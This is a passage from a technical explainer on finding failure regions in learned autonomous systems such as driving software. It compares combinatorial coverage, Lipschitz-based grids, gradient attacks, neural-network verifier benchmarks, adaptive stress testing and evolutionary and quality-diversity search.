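Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. If the car always fails in rain at night, test 4 exposes the problem, but if it fails only when rain, night and a dark coat coincide, it passes all four tests.

The savings grow quickly with the number of factors. For ten yes-or-no factors, 13 tests can cover every combination of values for any three factors, while a full grid has 1,024 tests. Lanus and Freeman note in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that, for a fixed t and a fixed number of levels, the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors. A case study of automatic emergency braking in *BayesFLo* (2024) covered every pair of levels across 15 factors in 23 runs, six of which failed. Each failed run contains many pairs, so finding which of them caused the failure takes further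 analysis.

Testers can also measure how many combinations an existing set of tests covers. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses two measures that can differ considerably. One is the share of all possible pairs of levels that the tests contain, and the other is the share of factor pairs that have all their combinations tested. Without test 4, the small table would still contain 9 of the 12 possible pairs of levels, or 75%, but the second measure would be 0% because no two factors would have all four of their combinations.

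They developed the method to assess tests of spacecraft software. Engineers had written 7,489 tests for a system with 82 variables and about 2 × 10²⁵ possible settings, without aiming for combinatorial coverage. For 82% of the pairs of variables, the tests contained every combination of values, and for about 98% they contained at least three-quarters. NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* (2016) gives the share of all combinations covered by this and other conventionally designed test suites:

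| Test suite | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft control | 94% | 83% | 67% | 54% | – |
| Spacecraft component control | 96% | 92% | 82% | 66% | 47% |
| Aircraft system | 100% | 100% | 99% | 70% | – |
| Train control | 83% | 55% | 32% | 18% | 10% |

Two suites for data-analytics software covered only 12% of pairs and 1% of triples.

Kuhn and colleagues write that testers can be confident the software works correctly for the combinations in passing tests. That is reasonable if a combination that can trigger a fault always does, as is often the case in a hand-written program. In a learned system, rain and night together might cause a failure at some speeds but not others, and one passing test of the pair covers only one speed.

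The choice of levels matters just as much. The nine tests at the corners, midpoints and centre of the toy square cover every combination of three speeds and three sun heights, so they have 100% two-way coverage, but they all miss the hole.

### When a finite grid gives a guarantee

A dense grid can rule out a failure region of a given size, but a smaller one might still fit between the tests. To rule out failures of every size, the tester needs to know how fast performance can change. The usual form of this knowledge is a *Lipschitz constant*, a number L such that

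|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × (distance between x and y)

for every two scenarios x and y. If a test at x scores m above the threshold, the score cannot fall to the threshold within a distance of m/L. Every scenario closer than that passes.

The toy surface is steepest at a distance s from the centre of the hole, where its slope is e^(−1/2)/s, or about 14.3, so this is the smallest valid L. A test with a perfect score of 1 is 0.5 above the threshold, so it clears a disc of radius 0.5/14.3, or 0.035. A grid needs 21 levels of each factor, or 441 tests, to bring every scenario within 0.035 of a test. If all 441 scored at least 0.981, the tester would have proved that the car passes everywhere in the square. On the toy surface, with the hole centred at (0.7, 0.3), three of the tests fall in the hole.

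In d dimensions, the number of levels must be at least √d × L/(2m), and the number of tests is that figure, rounded up, to the power d. The table compares this with the cost of hitting a ball of radius 0.05, keeping L at 14.3 and m at 0.5:

| Factors | Random tests for a 95% chance of hitting the ball | Grid tests certain to hit the ball | Grid tests that could rule out all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
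| 2 | 380 | 225 | 441 |
| 3 | 5,720 | 5,832 | 15,625 |
| 5 | 1.8 million | 6.4 million | 34 million |
| 10 | 12 trillion | 1.1 quadrillion | 42 quadrillion |

Tests alone cannot establish L, because the steepest slope between any two of them shows only that L is at least that large. The nine tests of the toy square all score almost exactly 1, so a tester who estimated L from them would get a value near zero and declare the whole square safe. A pass-or-fail score for the underwater vehicle that abandoned its mission when it judged its battery too low jumps at the boundary, so no finite L exists. Researchers can compute bounds on L for some neural networks from their weights, but f also depends on the vehicle, the sensors and the surroundings.

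### Do failures depend on only a few factors?

Advocates of combinatorial testing reasonably respond to these enormous numbers by arguing that real failures seldom depend on ten factors at once. A failure that requires particular settings of six yes-or-no factors fills 1/64 of the space, however many other factors there are, so 191 random tests have a 95% chance of hitting it.

There is strong evidence that failures in conventional software involve only a few factors. *How Can We Provide Assured Autonomy?* (Kuhn, 2024) reports that NIST studied 15 years of medical device recalls and found that a single factor caused 65% of the software faults, and one or two factors caused 96%. Across browsers, servers, databases and other software, the researchers had seen no failure that involved more than six factors.

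NIST's *Autonomous Systems* extends the argument to self-driving cars and recommends testing all combinations of five to seven factors. It attributes one fatal crash to four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle. It quotes a comparison of testing methods for automated driving in which three-way tests found every type of fault, while random and search-based testing sometimes missed some.

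But the reason for expecting few factors is weaker for a learned system, because every input to a network can affect its output, whereas a programmer's faulty condition usually involves only a few variables. Crash investigators may also identify four factors without showing that the others made no difference. Even a failure that depends on only six factors can be hard to find if each factor has many levels. Six factors with ten levels each have a million combinations, and random testing needs about three million tests for a 95% chance of hitting a particular one.

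Some results on learned systems support the idea. Lanus and Freeman describe a model trained to recognise aircraft in satellite images of Southern California, which did worse on images of Northern California. A model trained on the northern images showed no such drop on the southern ones, even though, by Kuhn's figures, it had about half as many training images. The northern set contained a larger share of the southern set's two-way combinations than the southern set did of the northern set's. So pairs of factors helped explain where the model would do badly, at least in this one comparison.

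Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tested the idea more directly in *TestifAI*, using five image and language tasks. They altered the inputs in up to four ways, such as blurring, brightening and zooming an image, each at several strengths. With three kinds of alteration, there were 216 combinations. They ran the 91 that involved at most two kinds, trained a statistical model on the results, and used it to predict accuracy on the other 125. Over large groups of combinations, including tests with four kinds of alteration, the predicted average accuracy was off by less than 7%.

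In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) asked four models 1,500 questions about images. They altered the image in five ways and the wording in five ways, each at four strengths, which gave 400 combinations per question. For 540 questions, Qwen2.5-VL, one of the models, passed every test that altered only the image or only the wording. When both were altered, it failed only 0.5% of the tests on these questions, but it failed at least one test on 29% of the questions. In one case, neither a slight blur nor a few miswritten characters alone changed the model's answer, but together they changed it from "Black" to "Brown".

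The two results are compatible because Arif and colleagues predicted averages over many inputs. A prediction that may be off by several percentage points cannot reveal a failure rate of 0.5%, so low-order tests can predict average performance well and still miss small failure regions.

Wan and Wang treated the type and strength of each alteration as four factors. Pairwise covering arrays of 25 tests found 53–57% of the vulnerable questions for the two Qwen models, compared with about 43% for random selection and 65–68% for starting with the strongest alterations. Reruns reproduced about 90% of the failures, so most were probably not due to chance. Both models are small by current standards, and the exact rates may not carry over to stronger ones.

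Interactions among many factors also appeared in a simulated autonomous boat searching for a vessel in distress, though the boat may not have been a learned system. Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues, who describe the tests in *Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors*, had expected such interactions to be insignificant. In one part of the operating space, eight tests chosen to balance the factors produced six failures. Testing all 64 combinations of the same factor levels produced 40 failures and showed that interactions among more than two factors contributed. The eight tests gave a fair idea of how common failures were, but missed 34 failing combinations. Changing one factor at a time from the normal case would have found none of the failures.

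Haugen and colleagues also found a hole inside a region where the boat otherwise did well. Eight tests with every factor shifted by 0.08% of its range all failed, and eight with shifts of 0.16% all passed. They put the chance of failure in the surrounding area, which extended 10% either way, at roughly 1%, but that figure compares widths along one factor. If the hole is equally narrow in all six factors, it fills at most 0.016⁶ of that area, or about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Hitting a hole that small in a few dozen tests would be extremely unlikely, so it may well be longer in directions that the tests did not try.

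When only a few tests can be run, choosing them by past failures may work better than choosing them for coverage. Wan and Wang ranked the joint alterations by how often each had made three other models fail on a separate set of images. Testing the top 25 found about 80% of the vulnerable questions for each Qwen model, while the pairwise arrays found little more than half.

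## Why do gradient-based methods miss failure regions?

A grid or a covering array fixes every test in advance. A tester can instead use each result to choose the next scenario to test, moving in whichever direction performance gets worse. When the slope of the performance surface gives that direction, the method is a *gradient search*.

The gradient of f at a scenario x, written ∇f(x), is the list of slopes at x, one for each parameter. The search starts somewhere, computes the gradient, and takes a step downhill:

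new x = x − η∇f(x)

The number η sets the step length. The tester repeats the step until the score drops below the threshold or stops falling. If f is a probability of failure, the tester tries to raise it instead.

Neural networks suit this method because developers already train them with gradients. Backpropagation computes the slope of a network's output with respect to every input at once, with about as much computation as running the network a few times. Security researchers use it to make *adversarial examples*, slightly altered inputs that change a network's answer.

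### Through the network or through the whole system

In a test of TaxiNet, each camera image affects the steering, which affects where the aircraft is when the simulator draws the next image. A gradient through the network gives only the change in estimated position for a small change in each pixel, while a gradient through the whole system, including the steering, the aircraft's motion and the image rendering, gives the change in the final score for a small change in the time of day.

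A tester looking for bad scenarios needs the gradient of the whole system. Following the network's gradient leads to an altered image that usually no time of day or type of cloud would produce.

If the simulator does not provide gradients, the tester can estimate them by slightly changing one parameter at a time and rerunning the scenario. With six parameters, each gradient takes seven runs, so the 4,000 runs that Fremont and colleagues made would have been enough for about 570 gradients. One of their six parameters, cloud type, has no intermediate values and therefore no slope.

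### A search on the toy square

On the toy surface, the slope at a distance r from the hole's centre is (r/s²) × exp(−r²/2s²). It falls to nearly zero a short way outside the hole, and at r = 0.3 it is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. A search starting there would need about 2.6 billion steps to reach the hole with a step size of η = 0.001, which is small enough to settle at the bottom without overshooting. This would take about a month at a thousand steps a second.

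Rounding makes the problem worse. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, the score at every point more than 0.25 from the centre rounds to exactly 1, so a tester who estimates slopes there by changing the parameters slightly gets zero.

Many attacks ignore the gradient's length and use only its direction. With perfect arithmetic, this would rescue the search, because even a slope of 2 × 10⁻⁹ points straight at the hole. But it works only if nothing else affects the score. Suppose the car also does slightly worse at higher speeds, losing 0.05 between 10 and 60 km/h:

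f(x) = 1 − 0.05u − exp(−r²/2s²)

Here u is the speed, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The car still passes everywhere outside the hole. At a distance of 0.3 from the centre, the new trend is about 20 million times steeper than the dip, and the dip is steeper only within about 0.165 of the centre. A search that starts farther out drifts towards 60 km/h and finds the hole only if the hole lies in its path.

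| Starting scenario | Where the search ends |
|---|---|
| 20 km/h, sun at 15° | In the hole |
| 20 km/h, sun at 23° | In the hole |
| 20 km/h, sun at 30° | At the 60 km/h edge, where the car passes |
| 50 km/h, sun at 15° | In the hole, after moving back towards lower speeds |
| 55 km/h, sun at 15° | At the 60 km/h edge |

Tracing these paths numerically shows that nearly every search that starts below 45 km/h, with the sun within about 9.5° of the hole's centre, ends in the hole. In total, searches from about 31% of the square end there. This set of starting points, called the hole's *basin of attraction*, is about 40 times larger than the hole.

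Nine random starts therefore have a better than 95% chance of finding the failure. With steps of 0.01, they use about 400 simulations, while random testing needs roughly 380 for the same chance. Longer steps would require fewer simulations.

The advantage grows with the number of factors, but not enough to make the search practical. If the failure depended on ten factors and the same trend ran along one of them, the basin would fill about 8 × 10⁻⁷ of the space. That is three million times the volume of the hole, but a 95% chance of finding the hole would still take about four million starts and 200 million steps.

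### Local minima and missing slopes

In the toy example, the 60 km/h edge is a *local minimum*, a place where the score is lower than anywhere nearby but not the lowest overall. Structural engineers have long dealt with the same problem. To estimate how likely a bridge or beam is to fail, they often rescale the uncertain loads and strengths so that each follows a bell curve centred on zero, then search downhill for the nearest point on the failure boundary. If that point is at distance β, the failure probability is roughly Φ(−β), the share of a bell curve lying more than β standard deviations below its mean. If the search settles on a failure at distance 4 when there is another at distance 3, the estimate is 0.003% instead of 0.13%, about 43 times too low.

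*Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (Vořechovský, 2022) reviews the weaknesses of gradient-based methods. These methods rely on performance declining steadily towards the failure, and on a complicated surface the search may get stuck. Repeating the search may not help if every run starts from the same central point.

He was mainly concerned with models that return only "success" or "failure". A *pass-or-fail score* has a slope of zero everywhere except on the failure boundary, where the slope is undefined, so a gradient search never moves. His method needs only the category of each result. It next tests the point expected to settle the classification of the most probability mass, which tends to refine the known boundary while still exploring elsewhere. But he assumed that failures are not scattered over too many separate regions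 of almost zero size, which excludes the worst form of the Swiss-cheese problem.

A gradient-based search can miss failures beyond a *jump* in the score, even when the score is graded. Suppose a car brakes hard only if its detector's confidence passes a cut-off, and that along some parameter z the score is 0.8 + 0.1z up to z = 0.62 and 0.2 beyond it. At z = 0.6 the slope is positive, so a search for lower scores moves towards z = 0, even though a failure lies only 0.02 in the other direction. Automatic differentiation software computes the slope only for the branch of the program that the run took, so the slope does not reflect the jump to the other branch. The underwater vehicle's battery rule produces a jump of this kind.

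Some simulators provide no gradients, and some occasionally return no result, as in Vořechovský's example of structural models whose solver fails to converge for certain inputs.

In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) tested two driving planners, the components that choose a car's path, without using gradients. They looked for perception errors that would score well on standard measures of perception quality but still cause a collision. They expected that adding small random errors to perfect perception would not work, because the planners should tolerate most of them.

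So they started from a failure. They deleted another vehicle from the planner's view for a whole simulated run, checked that the car crashed, and shortened the deletion by repeated halving until the crash only just occurred. They then used random changes to make the error look more and more harmless. The method found such errors for both planners, and the researchers report that these failures are isolated in the space of planner inputs.

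### When the slope misleads

A gradient can be large and correct but still not help a search find failures. For example, suppose the toy surface also had a ripple that raised and lowered the score by 0.001 and repeated every 0.001 along the speed axis. The ripple would be too small to see on a plot, but its slope would reach 6.3, more than a hundred times that of the trend. The search would settle at the nearest local optimum created by the ripple instead of following the trend. Small irregularities like this can come from a network, or from a simulation in which many time steps amplify a small change.

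Randomness between runs has a similar effect. Suppose the score in a fixed scenario varies with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the tester estimates a slope from two runs at parameter values 0.02 apart. The error in the slope is typically about 0.7, compared with a true trend of 0.05. The tester would have to average about 200 such pairs just to make the error as small as the trend.

Vořechovský points out that two formulas for the score can put the failure boundary in the same place but lead these methods to different failure probabilities, because the slopes on the way to the boundary differ. For the braking car, the gap in metres and the gap divided by the speed reach zero in the same scenarios, but a search may take a different route with each.

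### Failures planted where gradients do not find them

Nobody has a complete list of a real system's failures, so it is hard to measure how often a gradient search misses them. One way around this is to build networks with known failures.

Developers of neural-network verifiers needed networks with known counterexamples that gradient attacks miss. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a set, for example that a classifier gives the same answer everywhere in a small box around an image. A single counterexample disproves the property, so many verifiers run a gradient attack before attempting a proof. If the attack finds nothing and one verifier then reports a proof, the others may have no way to check it. In a 2023 competition, no tool found a counterexample for one set of problems, and the verifier Marabou reported proofs for all of them. Those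 proofs later turned out to be unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 small networks to contain hidden counterexamples. Each input was a random list of 10, 25 or 75 numbers between −1 and 1, with one of two labels. For each network, they chose ten inputs, drew a box extending 0.2 or 0.5 in every direction around each one, and picked a random point near the edge of each box. They trained the network to give the wrong answer at that point and the right answer at every other point in the box that an attack could find.

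These aims conflict, and the researchers needed two techniques to reconcile them. They aimed for an answer that was only slightly wrong, because attacks found a strongly wrong one more easily. They also trained on the attacks from the latest 300 rounds, because correcting the network's answer to only the newest attack often made its answers to earlier ones wrong again.

To test whether the planted counterexamples were well hidden, they used *projected gradient descent*, which starts at a random point in the box, follows the gradient, and moves back inside whenever a step leaves the box. They ran it from 1,000 starting points with 5,000 steps each, or five million steps per box, and also ran AutoAttack, a collection of strong attacks. All 260 planted points were real counterexamples, and the attacks missed 206 of them (79%).

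This proves that a network can fail in places that a very thorough gradient search misses. It doesn't show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers trained the networks against the same kind of attack they later used to test them. Random tests can miss such failures too. In one network with 25 inputs, the planted points were on average only 0.00026 from an input that the network got right. If the failure region were a cube extending that far in each direction, it would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the box.

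Splitting the input box into smaller ones helps a little. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the study, gives results for each network. When α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, split the box, it found 7 of the 206 hidden counterexamples within its limit of 100 seconds per problem. The researchers explain that it may attack the smaller boxes separately.

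The benchmark also showed that α,β-CROWN and another tool, NeuralSAT, had "verified" boxes that contained planted failures. Both relied on a software package that mishandled one type of network layer, a bug its developers have since fixed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version of the benchmark in which every problem had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicated a bug.

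Verifiers had become much better at these problems by 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a new version of the benchmark with 60 problems, some of which have no counterexample. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, found 45 counterexamples and gave one wrong answer. Vibecheck found 39, and the next best tool found 14.

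According to the competition report, the best tools compute guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a whole box of inputs, and split the box or the network's internal cases when the bounds are too loose. They can rule out parts of the problem and concentrate on the rest, even where the slope is uninformative. So a method that uses the network's weights more fully may find failures that grad. methods miss. But the networks these tools check are tiny compared with a simulated vehicle and its surroundings.

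The competition results also show that the planted failures are unusual. A tool called N2v found 1,031 counterexamples on the other problems in the main track, 91% as many as α,β-CROWN, but on SoundnessBench it found 31% as many as α,β-CROWN. Most counterexamples in ordinary benchmarks seem fairly easy to find.

In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) proved that 225 problems contained no counterexample, then ran verifiers on them. They argued that proving a network safe is harder than showing it is unsafe, because gradient attacks often expose unsafe networks quickly. Several verifiers reported counterexamples that could not exist. Many of these errors came from rounding, for instance when the box of inputs being checked reached 99.9% of the way to the nearest real failure. In a separate test with boxes that extended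 just past that failure, a bug, since corrected, led one verifier to falsely claim that it had proved the network safe.

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana, 2017) compared gradient-based methods with exhaustive checking on more natural changes to images, such as rotation and blurring. An image has finitely many pixels, so each change, within given limits, can produce only finitely many different images, and the paper's tool, VeriVis, checks them all. The paper reports that VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many violations as gradient-based methods did. The systems are long out of date, and 64.8 was the best case. A count of violations also favours exhaustive checking, since a hundred neighbouring images in one failure region count as a hundred violations, while a gradient search may stop at one. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that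 gradient-based methods leave a region unmapped than that they miss it altogether. Exhaustive checking was practical only because each change had very few parameters.

### Instability that the data cannot reveal

Training minimises a *loss*, a measure of the network's errors on its training examples. In *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) proved that a network with no errors on either its training or its test data can still be unreliable close to those data.

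Their construction can be pictured as a network with n inputs that answers "yes" inside a cube or on its surface, and "no" outside. About half of the data sit exactly on the cube's corners, and the network classifies every example correctly. But a small random nudge keeps a corner point inside the cube only if all n of its coordinates move inwards, which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. With ten inputs, more than 99.9% of nudges to corner points change the answer.

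A slightly larger cube would put the corner points safely inside. The network for that cube has the same architecture and also has zero loss. Its weights can be made arbitrarily close to those of the fragile network, because shrinking all the relevant numbers together leaves the yes-or-no answers unchanged. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't favor the robust network over the fragile one.

The theorem makes "about half" precise. With M examples, the probability is at least 1 − exp(−2q²M) that at least a share 1/2 − q of them are unstable. For 10,000 examples and q = 0.02, the probability is at least about 99.97% that at least 4,800 are unstable.

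Gradients through this network don't help a tester find the instability. Inside the cube, the pass-or-fail output and the value the network computes before it are both flat, so their gradients are zero. A few small random changes to the inputs would expose the problem immediately. A tester would miss it only by checking the data and the loss without testing points near the data.

Another part of the theorem describes instability that nudging the data would also usually miss. For some distributions, a network can be stable around every training and test example and still be unstable at a future one. With n inputs, the chance that a new example is unstable is k/2ⁿ⁺¹, where k depends on the distribution. For 20 inputs and k = 1, that is about one example in two million, so a data set of 100,000 examples would contain no unstable ones 95% of the time. The same calculation gives the chance that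 random tests all miss a small failure region.

These proofs show only that such cases exist. The data distributions are artificial, with examples placed exactly on the decision boundary, and the theorem does not establish how often ordinary training produces such a network. Bastounis and colleagues suggest that adversarial training, which adds perturbed copies of each example, might remove the first kind of instability, but checking every point around each example becomes impractical when there are many inputs.

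### Where gradients work well

Gradient attacks on images succeed because many tiny changes add up, an advantage that most scenario searches lack. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by its full range would change the network's output by 0.01 if the slope stayed constant. Shifting every number by 1/255 of its range, too little to notice, would then change the output by about 5.9 if all the shifts followed the gradient. Random shifts of the same size would largely cancel and typically change it by about 0.015. Following the gradient is therefore nearly 400 times as effective, and backpropagation computes the gradient in a single pass.

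With so many inputs, even very gentle slopes add up to a large effect. A driving scenario described by six or ten parameters has too few inputs for this, so if the score is flat in all of them, changing them all together still has little effect.

Testers can partly compensate for these limits. *Restarts* help when the basin of attraction is large, as on the toy surface with the trend. *Graded scores* help when a pass-or-fail result hides a gradual decline. For collisions, Sadeghi and colleagues suggest using the closest distance between the car and any other road user. *Differentiable simulators* compute gradients through the physics, sometimes only approximately, but the gradient is still zero where performance is flat. Sadeghi and colleagues mention earlier work that used such simulators to search for dangerous driving scenarios.

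*Smoothing* replaces the score at each scenario with an average over its neighbourhood. This removes small ripples and widens holes. If the tester averages the toy surface with a bell-shaped weight of standard deviation 0.1, the slope at 0.3 from the centre rises from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.086, which is steeper than the trend.

However, the tester has to estimate the average from random draws. From 0.3 away, only about one draw in 600 lands in the hole, and the estimate stays flat until one lands in or near it. Finding the hole therefore still depends on random sampling. The smoothed dip also gets shallower as factors are added. Smoothing reduces its depth from 1 to 0.15 in two dimensions and to less than 0.0001 in ten.

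### What an unsuccessful search rules out

The rule of three applies to gradient searches as well as to single tests. If K searches start from independent random scenarios and none reaches a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that searches would reach a failure from at most about 3/K of the operating space. For 1,000 searches, that limit is about 0.3%.

This is a limit on the size of basins of attraction, so its usefulness depends on how much larger they are than the failure regions. On the toy surface with the trend, 1,000 searches that found no failure would be overwhelming evidence against a hole whose basin fills 31% of the square. With a pass-or-fail score, the basin is no larger than the hole, so 1,000 searches give exactly as much evidence as 1,000 random tests, however many steps each search takes.

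Gradient-based methods therefore miss failure regions only under some conditions. They are efficient when performance declines towards a failure over a wide area and the tester can compute that decline. They offer no advantage over random testing when performance stays flat and passing right up to the region's edge, and they can do worse when a slope leads elsewhere. A tester who has found no failures usually cannot tell from the search alone which case applies.

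## Do other search methods find all the failures?

A tester without a usable slope can still run a scenario and use its score to choose the next one. These searches work with black-box simulators, can cross jumps in the score, and often find a first failure sooner than random testing. But most of them look for the worst scenario, and a search can find it while missing entire failure regions.

### Breeding bad scenarios

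An *evolutionary algorithm* starts by scoring a population of, say, 20 random scenarios. *Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Humeniuk and Khomh, 2025) describes three operations that produce the next generation. *Selection* gives the scenarios in which the system did worst a better chance of becoming parents. *Crossover* combines two parents, perhaps taking the car's speed from one and the sun's height from the other, and *mutation* changes some of the values at random. The algorithm scores the children, keeps the 20 parents and children on which the system did worst, and repeats. A *particle swarm* is similar but uses moving points, each heading towards the worst scenarios that it and the rest of the swarm have visited.

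*Bayesian optimisation* suits simulations that are too slow to run on whole populations of scenarios. It fits a surrogate model, usually a Gaussian process, to the completed tests, then runs a scenario where the predicted score is low or very uncertain. Because the usual aim is to find the single lowest score, the search stops testing a region once the model predicts with high confidence that no score there is below the current minimum, even if the system fails throughout the region.

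Evolutionary search can lose a failure region, as can happen if we add a second hole to the toy square, centred on 20 km/h with the sun at 40°. This hole has the same shape as the first but is shallower, with a score of 0.2 at its centre instead of 0. With a threshold of 0.5, it covers about 0.53% of the square, two-thirds as much as the first hole. But every scenario within 0.028 of the first hole's centre scores below 0.2, so once the population consists of 20 such scenarios, nothing from the second hole can survive selection. The search will keep finding new failures, all within about 1.4 km/h and 1.4° of the first hole's centre.

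Crossover doesn't help here, because a child of one parent from each hole might combine 45 km/h with a sun at 40°, where the car passes the test. Making the holes equally deep usually just delays the population's convergence on one hole, because whichever hole has a few more survivors by chance also produces more children.

Missing the milder failures matters more because a system that passes a hard test cannot always be relied on to pass easier ones. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) found this problem in most of the eight open autopilots they tested. A search that concentrates on the most severe conditions and finds no failures is therefore weak evidence about ordinary conditions.

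### Searching for the most likely failure

Some failures require such a strange series of events that nobody will ever see them. *Adaptive stress testing*, which Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied to a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions, looks for the most likely path to a failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) gives the problem as

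maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E

Here the s are the successive states of the simulation, the a are the disturbances at each step, and E is the set of failures. A second learning agent chooses the disturbances. It earns reward for causing a failure and loses reward for choosing improbable disturbances.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) used the method on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The agent controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. At each step, it lost more points the more unusual its action was. If a run ended without a collision, the agent lost 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every unit of distance between the car and the pedestrian at the end.

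The agent learned to make the pedestrian walk into the side of the car, and the car was usually not at fault. In a second test, with two cars and two pedestrians, most failures were versions of one event, in which the leading car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian walked up to it.

The researchers changed the reward in two ways. They first counted only collisions in which the car had broken safe-driving rules, and the agent then found cases where the car failed to stop for a pedestrian in front of it. They also gave the agent a higher reward for failures whose paths differed from those of failures it had already found. The changes produced a wider range of failures, but without a list of all the failures, nobody could tell how many kinds were missing.

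Rewarding likely actions can also prevent a search from finding any failures, because the agent may learn to take only likely actions, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. Their alternative returns to promising earlier states and explores from there. It found failures without any reward for bringing the car and pedestrian closer together.

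Even a perfect search for the most likely failure can miss the region where most failures occur. Suppose one failure path has a probability of one in a million, while another region contains 10,000 paths, each with a probability of one in ten million. The second region accounts for a thousand times as many failures, but the search returns the single path.

### Measuring how much of the failure region a search covers

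Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, compared search methods by where the failures they found lay. They tested two systems. The first was an industrial automated parking system, which had to avoid a pedestrian who stepped out from behind an obstacle. The searches varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian started walking. The second was a network that recognises handwritten digits, tested on altered images of the digit 5.

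They tried NSGA-II, a widely used evolutionary algorithm, and OMOPSO, a particle swarm algorithm, both of which handle several scores at once. For the parking system, the scores were the distance between the car and the pedestrian and the car's speed when the two were closest. The algorithms favour *Pareto-optimal* scenarios, meaning that no other scenario is worse on one score and at least as bad on the other.

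To find out where the failures really were, the researchers ran the parking system on a grid of 15,625 scenarios. They then defined a measure called Coverage Inverted Distance:

CID(A, Z) = (1/|Z|) × Σ (distance from z to the nearest point of A)

Z is the set of failures on the grid, A is the set of failures the search found, and the sum runs over every z in Z. A CID of zero means the search found every failure in the reference set. In one of their illustrations with two failure regions, the CID is 0.237 when the points are well spread over one region and absent from the other, 0.163 when each region has a handful of points, and 0.084 when more points are spread over both.

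Each search had 2,000 tests of the parking system, and the researchers repeated it ten times. They also used three definitions of failure, from loose to strict. The table gives the average CID, where lower is better:

| Share of the grid that failed | Random | NSGA-II | NSGA-II with diversity | OMOPSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
| 0.6% | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
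| 0.4% | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 |

In one run with the loosest definition of failure, NSGA-II found 429 failures clustered close together, while random search found 89 spread across the failure region. Across both systems, random search covered the failures significantly better than NSGA-II or OMOPSO in eleven of twelve comparisons, and the twelfth showed no significant difference.

NSGA-II was still quicker to a first failure. With the strictest definition it needed 3.4 rounds on average, compared with 10 for random search.

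The version with diversity also scored tests on their distance from earlier tests, and it replaced part of each generation with random scenarios. These changes closed about 52% of the gap between NSGA-II and random search. Random search was still significantly better in four of six comparisons, and there was no significant difference in the other two.

Sorokin and colleagues also give a geometric reason for the result. With two scores, the Pareto-optimal outcomes form at most a curve, which cannot cover the area that the failing outcomes fill. This argument is sound for the final set of solutions but less decisive for the experiment, which counted every failure found during the search, so the measurements are stronger evidence than the geometry.

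These results may not extend to a Swiss-cheese problem, where failure regions can be tiny. The smallest failure region in the study filled 0.4% of the grid, so 2,000 random tests could expect about eight hits. If a region fills one part in 100,000, the same 2,000 tests have only a 2% chance of hitting it, and a guided search that reaches it would easily do better. The grid would probably miss such a region too. CID is also an average, so overlooking a region that contains one of the 62 reference failures adds only 0.008 if the nearest failure found is 0.5 away. The study is strong evidence that a search can find many failures and still cover fairly large failure regions poorly, but it doesn't settle whether random or guided search is better at finding tiny ones.

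Pareto search can do well when the Pareto-optimal scenarios are the target. *TESTNAV* (2026) searched for combinations of alterations that damage a model's performance most while changing its input least. Its Pareto-guided search scored 0.704 for how quickly it recovered the full set of best trade-offs, compared with 0.510 for random search. A tester could recover all of these trade-offs and still not know where the milder failures are.

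### Keeping a varied archive

*Quality-diversity search* keeps failures of different kinds rather than only the worst one. In its best-known form, MAP-Elites, the tester chooses a few features that describe how a run went and divides their possible values into cells. Each cell stores the scenario that produced the worst run found so far with those features. The algorithm repeatedly picks a stored scenario, changes it slightly and runs the result. The search can therefore keep a shallow failure alongside a deep one, provided the features put them in different cells. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) used quality-diversity search to evolve terrains on which a walking robot's controller would fail in different ways. *Novelty search* ignores how badly a run went and favours runs that differ from earlier ones.

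In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues compared both methods with random testing on three trained controllers. One landed a simulated spacecraft, one walked on two legs over obstacles, and one drove a taxi around a grid. They gave each method 5,000 tests and repeated the experiment ten times.

On the spacecraft, MAP-Elites found 189% more distinct faulty behaviours than random testing, and novelty search found 138% more. The researchers described a behaviour by where the craft first touched the ground and how fast it was falling. On the other two controllers, neither method differed significantly from random testing in the number of faulty behaviours. Novelty search found 23% fewer faults than random testing in the taxi, but both methods found more in the walker.

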